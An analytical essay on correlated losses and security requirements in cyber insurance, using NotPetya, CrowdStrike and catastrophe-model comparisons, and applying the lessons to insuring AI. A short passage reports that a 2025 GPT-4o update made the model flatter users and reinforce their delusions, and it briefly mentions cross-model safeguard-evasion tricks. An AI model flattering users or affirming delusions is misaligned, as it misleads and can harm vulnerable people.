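A firm's demand for insurance depends partly on whether its own losses tend to happen together. Suppose a firm has 1,000 computers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a breakdown that costs $1,000. If the breakdowns are independent, the firm loses about $10,000 a year and rarely more than $20,000, which it can pay out of its budget. If all the computers break down together or not at all, the average loss is still $10,000, but the firm has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million. Many firms would pay well over $10,000 a year to avoid that risk.

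Global correlation affects what the insurer has to charge. If each claim costs $100,000, the insurer with 1,000 policies and an average of 18 claims a year has an expected cost of $1,800 per policy. It also needs enough money in reserve to survive a very bad year, say the worst in 200, and its investors want a 10% yearly return on that money.

- If all the claims were independent, the worst year in 200 would bring about 30 claims, or $3 million. The insurer would need $1.2 million beyond the expected cost, and the return on it would add $120 to each policy.
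- With the shared supplier, the worst year in 200 brings about 410 claims, or $41 million. The insurer needs about $39 million beyond the expected cost, which adds $3,900 to each policy.

The price rises from about $1,900 to $5,700 even though the average number of claims is the same. A real insurer could reduce the surcharge by buying reinsurance. A reinsurer can hold one fund against both hurricanes and cyberattacks because the two are unlikely to cause their largest losses in the same year. But according to Howden Re's *Cygenesis* (2026), a reinsurance broker's report, the ten largest cyber reinsurers hold about 87% of that market, so most of the reinsured losses from a shared failure would fall on the same few companies.

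Insurance therefore best suits risks, such as insider attacks, in which failures are strongly correlated within a firm but only weakly across firms. The table applies this idea to AI.

| Within one firm | Between firms | AI example | Effect on insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A chatbot gives one customer a wrong answer | Firms can bear the loss themselves |
| High | Low | A company gives its AI agent the wrong refund rules, and it repeats the mistake all day | Firms want cover, and insurers can afford to sell it |
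| Low | High | A common model makes occasional small errors at every company that uses it | Most losses fall below the retention |
| High | High | A bad update to a common model disrupts all its users' work at once | Firms want cover, but it is expensive or unavailable |

Böhme and Kataria simulated a market with different strengths of each correlation to find when insurance could exist. They also roughly estimated real correlations using data from honeypots, which are decoy computers that record attacks. Honeypots don't measure losses, though. Two firms may face the same worm on the same day, and only the one that neglected its updates will have a claim. Their companion paper, *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006), discusses how technical and managerial choices change both correlations. For example, a firm that runs several kinds of software is less likely to lose everything at once,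 so it needs insurance less.

### NotPetya

The most expensive shared failure on record for cyber insurers began in 2017, when hackers used a backdoor in Ukrainian tax software to plant NotPetya, malware that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. Investigators attributed it to Russia, and its apparent purpose was to disrupt Ukraine, but it spread to thousands of companies around the world. It infected 40,000 computers at the drug company Merck, according to Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023).

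Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, written two years after the attack, puts the total loss at $10 billion and the insured loss at over $3 billion. Two companies accounted for more than 80% of the insured loss. Without their claims, NotPetya would have cost insurers around $600 million or less, and might have looked like an ordinary bad month.

About 90% of the insured loss came from policies that were not sold as cyber insurance, mainly property policies, as Evans (2018) reported in *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber*. Insurers call this silent coverage. An actuary who studied only cyber insurance claims would have missed that share of the loss.

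Merck's property insurers refused to pay for its NotPetya losses, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike acts. Merck had $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million deductible. A New Jersey trial court ruled for Merck in January 2022, and an appeals court agreed in 2023 that the insurers had not shown NotPetya to be a "hostile" or "warlike" action. The insurers had conceded that "warlike" might not fit but argued for the broadest possible reading of "hostile". Eight of them, with about $700 million at stake, appealed to the state's supreme court and then settled confidentially, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with the insurer Zurich.

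If those eight insurers had won, NotPetya's insured loss would have been about a fifth smaller, even though the malware did the same damage. Insurers have since added cyber exclusions to property and liability policies, and the Lloyd's Market Association published four model exclusions for war and cyber war. Claims records from a repeat of NotPetya would therefore look very different, and would probably show a smaller loss. The AI exclusions of 2026 could similarly change how a shared AI failure appears in claims records.

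Other large events hardly appeared in claims. Verisk lists twelve cyber events from 1999 to 2017 with total losses of at least $500 million each, and only WannaCry and NotPetya cost insurers a meaningful amount. WannaCry, a worm that struck a month before NotPetya, caused $4 billion in losses, but insurers paid only $50 million to $60 million. Some loss estimates are rough, such as the one for a 2004 email worm, but even if half of the twelve were exaggerated, most of the large shared failures would still be missing from the claims record.

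### CrowdStrike

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers and led airlines to ground planes. Parametrix, an insurer that specializes in outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies alone lost $5.4 billion.

Insurers expected to pay much less. Fortune (2024) reported estimates of $300 million to $1 billion from Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, and $400 million to $1.5 billion from CyberCube. Parametrix expected insurers to cover 10% to 20% of losses at Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024). Guy Carpenter estimated that the outage affected fewer than 1% of companies worldwide with cyber insurance. In Insurance Insider US's *The legacy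 of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*, industry sources called the financial impact negligible and the event a "close call".

Insurers were partly lucky in the CrowdStrike outage. CyberCube's *Five lessons from the CrowdStrike outage* reports that CrowdStrike withdrew the update after about 90 minutes and that restoring 90% of systems took 19 hours. Guy Carpenter puts the recovery time at 12 hours. Cyber policies usually pay for lost income only after a waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours, and many companies recovered before that period ended or soon after. The update also went out during the working day in Asia, and a fix was ready by the time American offices opened. About two-thirds of insured cyber risk is in the United States, so the same mistake at 10 a.m. in New York would have cost insurers more.

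For some other shared failures, the number of companies affected was a poor guide to the insured loss.

| Event | Organizations affected | Total loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Not stated | $4 billion | $50–60 million |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Thousands | $10 billion | Over $3 billion |
| MOVEit file-transfer software, 2023 | About 2,620 | Not stated | About $500 million (preliminary) |
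| Change Healthcare payment system, 2024 | About 63,000 | Not stated | About $50 million (preliminary) |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8 million computers | $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies | $300 million to $1.5 billion |

Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025) reports that MOVEit cost insurers roughly $190,000 per affected organization and Change Healthcare about $800.

NotPetya was still the largest of these events for insurers in 2026, and Howden Re wrote in May that losses from cyber catastrophes remained far below the level that would shock the market. The next test may be a Microsoft failure. From November 12 to 13, 2026, most users of its Exchange Online email service could not reach their mailboxes for 23 hours and 50 minutes (Hinton, 2026, *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods*), about twice as long as a typical waiting period. Nir Perry of the cyber risk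 firm Cyberwrite said that claims will depend on policy wording and on whether customers can prove lost income. That may be hard for a shop whose tills kept working during the outage.

### How well scenarios matched events

Past claims can't show how bad a shared failure could be, so insurers pay for catastrophe models. A modeler describes thousands of possible events, such as a cloud outage or a worm, estimates how many insured companies each would hit and for how long, and gives each a yearly probability. The result is a curve showing the probability of exceeding each level of loss in a year. A 1-in-200-year loss has a modeled 0.5% chance of being exceeded in any year.

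Guy Carpenter ran the same worldwide portfolio, with $16.6 billion of premiums in 2024, through three commercial models.

| Model | 1-in-50-year loss | 1-in-200-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $24.9 billion | $45.6 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence | $9.3 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Moody's | $6.7 billion | $20.1 billion |

The models' highest estimate of a 1-in-50-year loss is almost four times their lowest. They agreed most on data theft, where insurers have plenty of past cases, and less on cloud outages, where insurers have almost none. Modelers use expert judgment where past cases are lacking, and Guy Carpenter calls all the models untested for large catastrophes.

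Experience can't show which one is right. Over 20 years, there is a 67% chance of no 1-in-50-year loss and a 90% chance of no 1-in-200-year loss. Cyber insurance has existed for less than 30 years, and for much of that time the market was small and covered different attacks from today's.

CyberCube estimated that the CrowdStrike outage would cost insurers 3% to 10% of a year's cyber premiums, a loss it expected once every two to six years. Yet it also said the outage could be the largest insured event in 20 years of cyber insurance. Even if such losses came once every six years on average, the chance of 19 earlier years without one would be about 3%. This suggests the model may predict mid-sized events too often, but growth in the market could explain much of the difference. Premiums among Guy Carpenter's clients rose by 23% a year from 2014, so a similar outage in 2014 would have cost about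 an eighth as much in dollars and could have gone unnoticed.

The models match experience better for ordinary losses. A Cyence estimate published by Guy Carpenter (2025) puts US insurers' 1-in-100-year loss at 174% of premiums, with 69% from everyday claims and 105% from a single catastrophe. Insurers' actual loss ratios in 2020 and 2021 were around 67%, close to the everyday part, but they have no past loss that resembles the modeled catastrophe.

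Scenarios have been better guides to how a failure might spread than to how much it would cost. *Triple threat* (Georgiou, 2024) presents a model that Beazley, Munich Re and Gallagher Re built together around three malware scenarios. In one, criminals hide destructive code in a routine update to widely used software, such as an antivirus program. The CrowdStrike outage spread the same way, but by accident. The scenario assumes 5 to 21 days of disruption, while most CrowdStrike customers recovered within a day. The model also ignores waiting periods, which did much to limit insured losses in 2024. CyberCube says that a malicious version of the CrowdStrike update would have been far worse.

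The most severe of the three scenarios would cost insurers more than twice their premiums, roughly as much as the worst cases in commercial models. The three companies found this agreement "somewhat reassuring", but it is weak evidence because experts with similar training chose the inputs in both cases. The companies deliberately picked extreme values and state that nobody can objectively assign a probability to the scenarios, so an insurer can use them to check whether it would survive, but not to set its prices.

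### What AI customers share

Companies that use AI depend on fewer suppliers than most software users do. Trout and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold more than 80% of the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that AI agents need. A few popular applications connect customers to the models, and a mistake in one of them can also reach everyone who uses it.

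Several recent failures affected many customers at once. In 2025 OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable. Many people found that it flattered users and reinforced their delusions, and OpenAI reversed the change after a week. Researchers also found a vulnerability in Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building AI agents, that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on it. They found other flaws in AI tools for programmers. In most such cases security researchers reported the problem before criminals used it widely. Trout and colleagues know of no shared AI flaw that has led to a major loss.

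Many companies can suffer a shared loss even when no AI model is faulty. For example, attackers could use a new model that is much better at finding security holes against thousands of companies that run the same software. Insurers have worried about this since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. In July, S&P Global quoted one market participant on mass claims from such attacks: "We haven't necessarily seen it so much yet."

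A court ruling can also cause correlated losses. If an appeals court ruled that companies are fully liable for whatever their chatbots tell customers, the expected cost of every policy that covers chatbots would rise at once. Under occurrence policies, the ruling could also bring claims for answers that chatbots gave years earlier, and no software fix could prevent those claims. Trout and colleagues cite the 1980s, when unexpected shifts in legal doctrine helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse.

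AI agents that interact could cause losses together even if they have no common supplier. Stock-trading programs have set off sudden crashes by reacting to each other's sales, and AI purchasing agents from many companies might disrupt prices or orders in a similar way. So far researchers have mostly seen such behavior in experiments and minor incidents. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than 50 people in the world study it full-time.

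### Backup providers and fast fixes

Most developers of AI applications keep a second model provider ready, according to Trout and colleagues, so an outage at one provider would not stop all the products that depend on it. Each provider also runs several model families, which tend to fail in different ways.

Backups work best when the failure is obvious. If a model stops responding, the application can automatically switch to a backup model. If it keeps responding but starts approving refunds that it should refuse, nothing triggers the switch, and Trout and colleagues note that AI agents often fail silently like this. A backup also doesn't help if it has the same weakness as the first model. Researchers have shown that some tricks for getting around a model's safeguards work on models from several companies.

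The backups could also fail together. If three providers had equal shares and all the customers of one moved to the other two, each of those two would have to handle 50% more work at once. Cloud companies have a long record of coping with such surges, but Trout and colleagues think model providers do not have one yet. They suggest a standard way to spread the extra demand, as well as circuit breakers that would isolate groups of misbehaving agents, similar to the trading halts on stock exchanges.

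Developers rebuild much of their AI software every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to do damage than asbestos, which led to claims for decades. But frequent updates also cause shared failures. An update caused CrowdStrike's outage, and a defect in a fix for Microsoft's own servers caused Microsoft's. An update that reaches every customer within an hour can spread a mistake as quickly as a repair. Releasing it to 1% of customers for a day first would limit the damage, but would leave the other 99% unprotected for that day.

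The size of these benefits is uncertain. CyberCube's *Reducing Cyber Catastrophe Risk* estimates that strong patching, divided networks and good backups could cut the largest losses by up to 57%, but that figure comes from a model of cyberattacks, and nobody has a comparable one for AI.

Insurers that name AI in their policies currently protect themselves by excluding large outages at model providers and keeping limits in the tens of millions of dollars. This is sensible for a new insurer, but it means that claims records could look much the same whether or not a provider had failed.

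### Everyday errors and shared failures

With good labels and usage figures, claims can measure everyday AI errors. If one airline's chatbot misquotes a refund rule, another airline's chatbot is no more likely to make a mistake, so last year's count is a reasonable guide to next year's until the models change.

Claims can also reveal small shared failures. If an insurer averages 10 independent AI claims a month, the chance of 25 or more in a given month is about 1 in 20,000. An insurer that sees 25 should suspect a common cause, and if its files record the model version, it can check whether most of the claims involve the same one. Such a cluster is useful evidence for a scenario because it shows how many customers a real flaw reached and how long they took to notice it.

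Insurers can estimate the risk of large shared failures only by using scenarios. To build one, an insurer could start by asking every customer which models and cloud services it depends on. Trout and colleagues say that nobody tracks these dependencies systematically. They cite nuclear power as an encouraging precedent, because by the 1970s insurers were rating accident risk well with very little claims data, helped by engineers who inspected the plants. But AI models change far faster than reactor designs, so they would need much more frequent inspections.

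Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, reports the reinsurer's view that, in extreme cases, many cyber losses occurring at once exceed what private companies can cover.

Even a careful scenario of a shared failure doesn't establish how likely that failure is. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 AI policies and about 10 everyday claims a year. Three providers each serve 267 of the customers, and the insurer's scenario assumes that a bad update from one of them would cause claims from a quarter of its customers, or about 67. If each provider has a 1% chance of such an update in a year, these updates add about 2 claims a year to the average, for a total of 12. If the chance is 10%, they add about 20, for a total of 30.

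Companies have used these models on a large scale for only about three years. Three years without such a failure would happen 91% of the time at the lower probability and 39% of the time at the higher one, so having had none so far is compatible with both. Ten years without one would make the 10% figure unlikely, since that would happen only about 4% of the time at that probability, but would be little help in telling a 1% chance from zero.

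## Whether insurers' requirements changed firms' security

Insurers can also try to prevent losses, for example by refusing to cover companies with poor computer security. There is good evidence that cyber insurers began to insist on certain security controls around 2020, but much less evidence that firms adopted them because insurers insisted. Insurers now commonly require several such controls, including multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login that needs a second proof of identity besides the password. People who hope that insurers will make AI safer often cite cyber insurance as proof that this approach works. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, for instance, says that insurers grew nervous about cyberattacks in the 2010s and that MFA became standard as a result.

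### What insurers asked applicants before 2020

In *Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms* (2017), Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues collected 24 application forms that British and American insurers and brokers wrote between 2008 and 2016. They compared the questions with two published security standards and counted how many forms covered each item.

| Security control | Forms with a question about it, out of 24 |
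|---|---|
| Protection against malicious software | 23 |
| Compliance with laws and contracts | 22 |
| Backups | 19 |
| Encryption | 18 |
| Security training for staff | 8 |
| Regular tests that backups can be restored | 5 |
| Inventory of devices and software | 0 |
| Email and web browser protections | 0 |

One of the two standards, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, ranks its controls by urgency. The first is an inventory of devices and software, which none of the forms covered. The top five also include limits on administrator accounts, which can change anything on a network. Only one form mentioned them, in a question about social media.

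Woods and colleagues suggest that insurers cared most about controls that reduce their own costs. Backups, for example, make recovery cheaper even though they don't keep attackers out. The researchers also note that insurers may have asked for more technical details after receiving the form. But few insurers checked the answers for themselves. For *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019), Panda, Woods and colleagues interviewed nine British underwriters, who decide whom an insurer covers and at what price. Eight used the forms, seven also telephoned applicants, three used outside audits, and only one used on-site audits.

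Adriko and Nurse (2024) repeated the exercise in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* with 68 forms from 2016 to 2023. The forms covered good practice reasonably well overall but still had gaps, especially in how companies manage security and how they respond to and recover from attacks.

An application form shows what an insurer wanted to know, but its questions put pressure on applicants only if a bad answer raises the price or leads to a refusal. For many years, bad answers seldom did either.

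### Discounts for better security

According to Woods and Moore's *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, a team led by Sasha Romanosky studied the prices insurers had filed with US regulators and found that 45% of the pricing formulas did not account for security. Other insurers offered discounts of up to 25%, but Panda and colleagues found that individual underwriters decided the size case by case. One underwriter told Woods and Moore that "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs", meaning careful records of network activity.

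Panda and colleagues' figures show how weak the incentive was. In one insurer's filing, an information firm with $40 million in yearly revenue paid $3,630 for $1 million of data breach cover. A 25% discount would save it about $908 a year. The researchers put the cost of a firewall, which blocks unwanted traffic to a network, at $2,960. That is more than three times the discount, so hardly any company would buy a firewall just to get it.

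Companies that already had a firewall could collect the discount without changing anything. Woods and Moore compare this to a cinema offering student tickets in the hope of persuading people to go to college. They add that a sensible company would already have any control worth its cost, because insurance covers only part of what an attack costs. However, one company's good security also protects the others that its infected computers might attack. An insurer that covers many companies benefits from all of that protection, so it might want to pay for more security than any single company would. In theory this is a good reason for larger discounts, but none of the underwriters Woods and Moore interviewed mentioned it.

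Contracts didn't require much either. For example, insurers rarely made cover depend on customers keeping their software up to date. Woods and Moore trace this partly to brokers, who earn a percentage of the premium and so have more reason to negotiate broad cover with few obligations than a low price. Brokers also steered applicants toward the insurers with the easiest application process. In *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, Woods writes that buyers sought out the underwriters with the lowest standards and prices, which kept better-informed insurers from using what they knew.

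Even major attacks changed underwriting little at first. In a 2017 survey of 395 insurance professionals, cited by Woods and Moore, only 15% said that events such as the WannaCry worm had a moderate or significant effect on underwriting, while 45% reported no effect.

*Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021), a report from the British defense think tank RUSI and the University of Kent, reached a similar conclusion from interviews and workshops. It found that most of the market had used neither financial incentives nor security obligations to improve customers' security. Woods or Nurse co-wrote nearly all of these studies, so they are not fully independent of each other. But the application forms, price filings and interviews are separate kinds of evidence, and they support the same conclusion.

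### The tighter market after ransomware

Insurers became much stricter when ransomware claims rose. Mott, Turner and colleagues (2023) interviewed 65 professionals in insurance, security, law enforcement and related fields between September 2021 and February 2022 for *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place*, another study involving RUSI and Kent. They then held a workshop that included 31 more. All 96 participants agreed that the market had tightened sharply, particularly from 2020. One said customers were paying twice as much for half the cover.

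Several underwriters could list the controls they wanted from memory. The most common were MFA, offline backups, regular software updates, a network divided into sections, limits on remote access, and endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches each computer for signs of an attack and can block it. A large broker would not discuss a policy until an applicant had five controls in place, including email filtering and tight management of administrator accounts. Hardly any of the 24 earlier forms had covered either of those two.

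The risk of being refused cover is a much stronger incentive than a discount. The information firm in the price filing would give up at most $908 a year by ignoring a discount, but if every insurer turned it down, it would have no cover. Companies that need insurance to win contracts would lose those contracts too.

The demands did not reach every organisation. Participants said that the smallest British firms could still buy standard policies with few questions, because an insurer loses little when a tiny company is attacked. Insurers also turned away whole sectors, such as local government and education, even when an applicant had good security. A school that would be refused anyway had no insurance reason to install MFA.

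Companies could also satisfy a requirement without becoming much safer. One customer truthfully reported that it had a backup procedure but had not made a backup for 18 months. Another had installed EDR everywhere and told its insurer so, but had not switched it from learning mode to the mode that blocks attacks. Insurers could not detect either problem with a yes-or-no question.

Checking applicants' security properly would have cost insurers too much. A security specialist said that a reasonable assessment costs at least £15,000 and that most organizations pay little more than that for the policy. Some insurers instead scanned applicants' systems from the internet, which is cheaper but can mislead. One scan rated a security company at very high risk of ransomware because of a training network the company had left open on purpose, and the scan missed everything else.

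Mott and colleagues conclude that the tighter market raised the security standards companies had to meet before they could buy cover. Their interviews support that, but are weaker evidence that companies improved their security as a result. Only seven of the 65 people interviewed worked for organizations that buy insurance. Another 30 worked in insurance, and would know what insurers required but not whether a customer would have installed MFA anyway.

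### What companies say in surveys

Sophos, which sells security software, surveyed 5,600 IT professionals in 31 countries for *The State of Ransomware 2022*. Among organizations with cyber insurance, 97% said they had changed their defenses to improve their insurance position, and 64% said they had added new technology or services.

These figures probably overstate insurers' influence. A company that installed MFA after a competitor was attacked, and then mentioned it on its insurance application, could honestly say it had improved its insurance position. The 97% also includes companies that made any change at all, such as adding a training session. Respondents have little reason to admit they did nothing, and Sophos gains if companies believe they need more security products to get cover. A more useful survey would ask which controls companies had planned or budgeted for before their insurers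 raised the subject.

Mott and colleagues cite the same survey's finding that 89% of recent ransomware victims had cyber insurance, compared with 70% of other organizations. Sophos itself says that cause and effect are unclear. Insurance might make companies careless, but some victims bought it after the attack, criminals may prefer insured targets, and companies that know they are vulnerable may be keener to buy cover.

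### False answers and audits after a claim

Companies can also say they have a control when they don't. In July 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had said in its application that it used MFA. Travelers said it learned after a ransomware attack that May that the manufacturer used MFA only to protect its firewall and not its server. The two sides agreed within weeks to cancel the policy, so the court never decided who was right.

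If Travelers was right, its requirement had changed what the company wrote on a form but not how it protected its server. The case may have made other applicants more careful, but nobody has measured that. In an earlier dispute, *Columbia Casualty v. Cottage Health*, an insurer refused to pay a healthcare company that had left systems on their factory settings and used software too old to receive security updates, although its application had said otherwise. In 2019 Panda and colleagues knew of no other case in which an insurer had refused a cyber claim for this reason. Insurers may have settled some disputes privately, but the researchers thought most insurers never audited a customer's security after a claim.

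Panda and colleagues used game theory to work out when an insurer should audit a customer's security. In their model, a company that says it has a security control gets a discount, and the insurer doesn't check at that point because most customers never make a claim. If the company later suffers a breach, the insurer can pay for an audit, and it refuses the claim if the audit shows that the company lied.

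The insurer's choice depends on how many of the companies that file claims have lied. If that share is *q*, the loss from a breach is *l* and the audit costs *a*, auditing every such claim saves money when

*q* · *l* > *a*

A typical breach costs $170,000, so a $5,000 audit is worthwhile if more than about 3% of claimants lied. The researchers found that audits can cost up to $100,000, and at that price auditing is worthwhile only if more than 59% lied.

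When lying is common enough to justify audits, the insurer still doesn't need to audit everyone. It can choose claims at random, often enough that lying no longer pays. A company that lies saves the discount *d* every year. It loses *l* only if it has a breach, which happens with probability *β*, and the insurer then audits it, which happens with probability *θ*. For a company that cares only about its average costs, the two balance when

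*d* = *β* · *θ* · *l*

With a 1.5% yearly chance of a breach and a $908 discount, *θ* is about 36%. With a 5% discount, worth $182, *θ* is about 7%. Larger discounts require more audits, which helps explain why an insurer that dislikes auditing might keep its discounts small. Fewer audits would deter a cautious company.

The model probably understates the value of auditing, because it assumes that customers who lie about their security are as common among companies with breaches as among all customers. But a company that lacks the control it claims to have is more likely to be breached. Panda and colleagues assume that a firewall cuts the chance of a breach by 80%, so if 2% of customers lied about having one, they would account for about 9% of the breaches. A $5,000 audit would then save about $15,700 per claim on average, before its cost. If only 2% of claims came from liars, the average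 saving would be $3,400, which is less than the audit costs.

In the model, each company's security is also already fixed when the company applies for insurance. The model can therefore show how to discourage false statements, but not whether audits would lead companies to install the control instead of giving up the discount.

### Other reasons to adopt MFA

Others besides insurers pushed for MFA. New York's financial regulator has generally required the companies it supervises to use it for remote access since 2018. Microsoft began switching it on by default for new business customers in 2019, and Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales, started requiring its customers to use it in 2022. Many companies also feared ransomware. Mott and colleagues cite research showing that awareness of ransomware led organizations to improve their security, especially their backups.

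Insurers tightened their requirements during the same years. A rise in MFA use from 2019 to 2022 would fit all of these explanations, so the timing alone can't show which one mattered. But the timing does count against the Tech Policy Press account, because insurers competed for most of the 2010s by asking little of firms.

Insurers' requirements also reached only some companies. In the British government's 2022 survey, which Mott and colleagues cite, 43% of businesses had some form of cyber insurance. Some of those had the standard policies that came with few questions. Insurers could have had a large effect on the other insured companies, but their requirements can't directly explain why uninsured companies adopted MFA.

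None of the studies described here has a comparison group of similar companies that did not face an insurer's demands. Suppose the share of insured companies with MFA rose from 40% to 75% over two years, while the share among similar uninsured companies rose from 30% to 50%. The best estimate of the insurers' effect would be the insured group's 35-point gain minus the uninsured group's 20-point gain, or 15 percentage points.

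Even this could be too high, because insurers also changed which companies they covered. If 50 of 100 insured companies have MFA and insurers drop 25 of those without it, the share with MFA rises from 50% to 67% even though no company has changed its security. A fair study would have to follow the same companies over time, including those that lost their cover.

Customers with different renewal dates offer a better comparison. Cyber policies last a year, so when an insurer introduced an MFA requirement in January 2021, a customer that renewed that month had to comply almost a year before one that renewed in December. A company's renewal month probably has little to do with how good its security is, so if the January customers adopted MFA earlier than the December ones, the requirement was very likely the reason. Insurers and brokers could do this study from their own files, since they have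 the renewal dates and many of them have yearly answers about MFA.

The comparison would also show how much sooner companies adopted MFA because of insurers' demands, since some would probably have adopted it eventually anyway. If a demand moved adoption from 2023 to 2021, those companies gained two years of protection, which is valuable but less so than a permanent improvement.

Insurers probably sped up the adoption of MFA and a few other controls among midsize and large customers after 2020, because they made the controls a condition of cover and customers had few other places to get it. How much of the rise they caused is unknown, and the surveys' near-universal figures do not establish it.

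### Whether the requirements loosened as prices fell

Cyber insurance prices fell for much of the period from 2023 to 2026. Before 2020, insurers competing for customers kept their security requirements light, so one might expect them to have done so again.

The detailed evidence stops too early to show whether insurers' requirements changed firms' security. Mott and colleagues finished their interviews in February 2022, and Adriko and Nurse collected their last forms in early 2023. Later accounts differ. Schwarcz and Wolff, two American professors who study cyber insurance, wrote in 2025 that many insurers still relied on questionnaires to avoid upsetting clients. Trout, of the AI insurer AIUC, wrote in January 2026 that cyber insurers had come to agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection and response, and now scanned their customers' systems continuously. Neither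 account compares requirements from year to year.

Application forms might not show a change in insurers' requirements. An insurer could keep asking about MFA but become more willing to accept applicants who answer "no". To detect this, a researcher would need to know how often each year insurers refused applicants who lacked a security control, and only insurers and brokers have those figures.

### The argument that insurers won't make AI safer

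In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security invited experts to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. It hoped that insurers would learn from claims which controls worked, reward customers who used them and update their requirements every year, faster than any regulator could. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that this didn't happen and that AI insurance will disappoint for the same reasons. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) responds directly to that paper. Trout did the underlying research before joining AIUC, a company that stands to gain if insurers take on this role.

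Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to face the same shortage of data that left insurers unprepared for ransomware, because AI harms are often hidden and AI changes quickly. Trout replies that every new risk lacks a history of losses, and that insurers can test AI systems directly and fairly cheaply, for example by attacking them on purpose. He cites nuclear insurers in the 1970s, who estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. Their estimate turned out to be roughly right, while a government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years.

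Trout's reply is strongest for accidental errors, which testers can count. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may be able to model crashes involving driverless cars. They worry more about harms that are hard to see, such as a chatbot failing to alert anyone about a suicidal user, and about deliberate attacks, where past data can mislead.

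The second problem is assessing each customer. Questionnaires can't show whether a company has set up its encryption properly, and AI systems are even harder to examine. Insurers lack the technical staff to do this, and brokers and clients want a quick application. Trout answers that cyber insurers have moved beyond yearly questionnaires to continuous scanning, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information. Trout and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. Insurers would track customers' use with help from the model providers, much as some car insurers track driving.

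The interviews by Mott and colleagues show that external scans are a poor substitute for a proper assessment. An insurer covering AI could do better by testing the customer's chatbot directly, but it would have to repeat the tests whenever the model or instructions changed, and a small customer's premium would not pay for many rounds. Thorough testing therefore seems most likely for products with many users, because an insurer can apply one test's results to all of them.

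Insurers also need to know which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff say that cyber insurers often lacked good evidence on this, partly because lawyers kept the details of attacks out of claims files. There is even less agreement on safeguards for AI, beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. Trout points to the consensus on multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection and response as a sign that insurers can find lasting safeguards. Consensus makes a requirement easier to enforce, since customers can't avoid it by switching insurers, but insurers could all agree on a control that does little. Only evidence linking the control to fewer claims would show that it works.

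Schwarcz and Wolff argue that because insurers can't measure security well, most set premiums by revenue and industry, and customers learn that better protection won't save them money. The price filings from before 2020 support this. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025), a paper on modeling cyber risk, also describes traditional underwriting as relying on industry, size, revenue and security surveys.

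Trout accepts that crude prices don't reward companies for being careful, but argues that they still discourage excessive activity, since a company that deploys more AI would pay more. That depends on how large the premium is. The information firm in the earlier example paid $3,630 on $40 million of revenue, or about 0.009%, which is too little to make a firm grow more slowly. A premium tied to AI use could matter more for a developer that needs billions of dollars of cover, if insurers were willing to sell it.

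Schwarcz and Wolff give less weight to the demands insurers made as a condition of cover. They mention that insurers sometimes require controls such as multi-factor authentication, but conclude that cyber insurance has done little to strengthen companies' security. That conclusion is fair for the years before 2020 but probably too harsh for the years after, when insurers refused cover far more than they offered discounts.

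They also warn that insurers will limit or exclude AI losses that could hit many customers at once, as cyber insurers have done. Trout agrees that they will if governments leave the market alone, but thinks insurers could do the most good by covering rare disasters. An insurer can't spread such losses across many customers, so it can control them only by inspecting customers and demanding safeguards. Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's inspections and demands more than make up for moral hazard, the loss of care that comes with being insured. This is easiest when companies already take too little care, as Trout thinks AI developers do because they are racing each other for customers.

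Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers may find it cheaper to reduce lawsuits than to reduce harm. Cyber insurers helped customers hire lawyers who kept investigations secret, and AI insurers could do the same or demand token safeguards that look good in court. Trout concedes almost all of this. He proposes laws that clarify who is liable and require companies to disclose more about their safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff likewise want rules on reporting, audits and testing, and praise a 2025 California law that makes large AI companies report their risks and safeguards.

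The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether insurers would demand anything useful if governments helped them. Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, in which AI developers would insure each other against catastrophes and inspect each other's safety. A developer could not easily avoid the inspections by switching to a more lenient insurer. Such switching was the main weakness of cyber insurance before 2020. But the developers would control the insurer that inspected them, and they might all prefer lenient standards. Trout answers that no single company would control the board.

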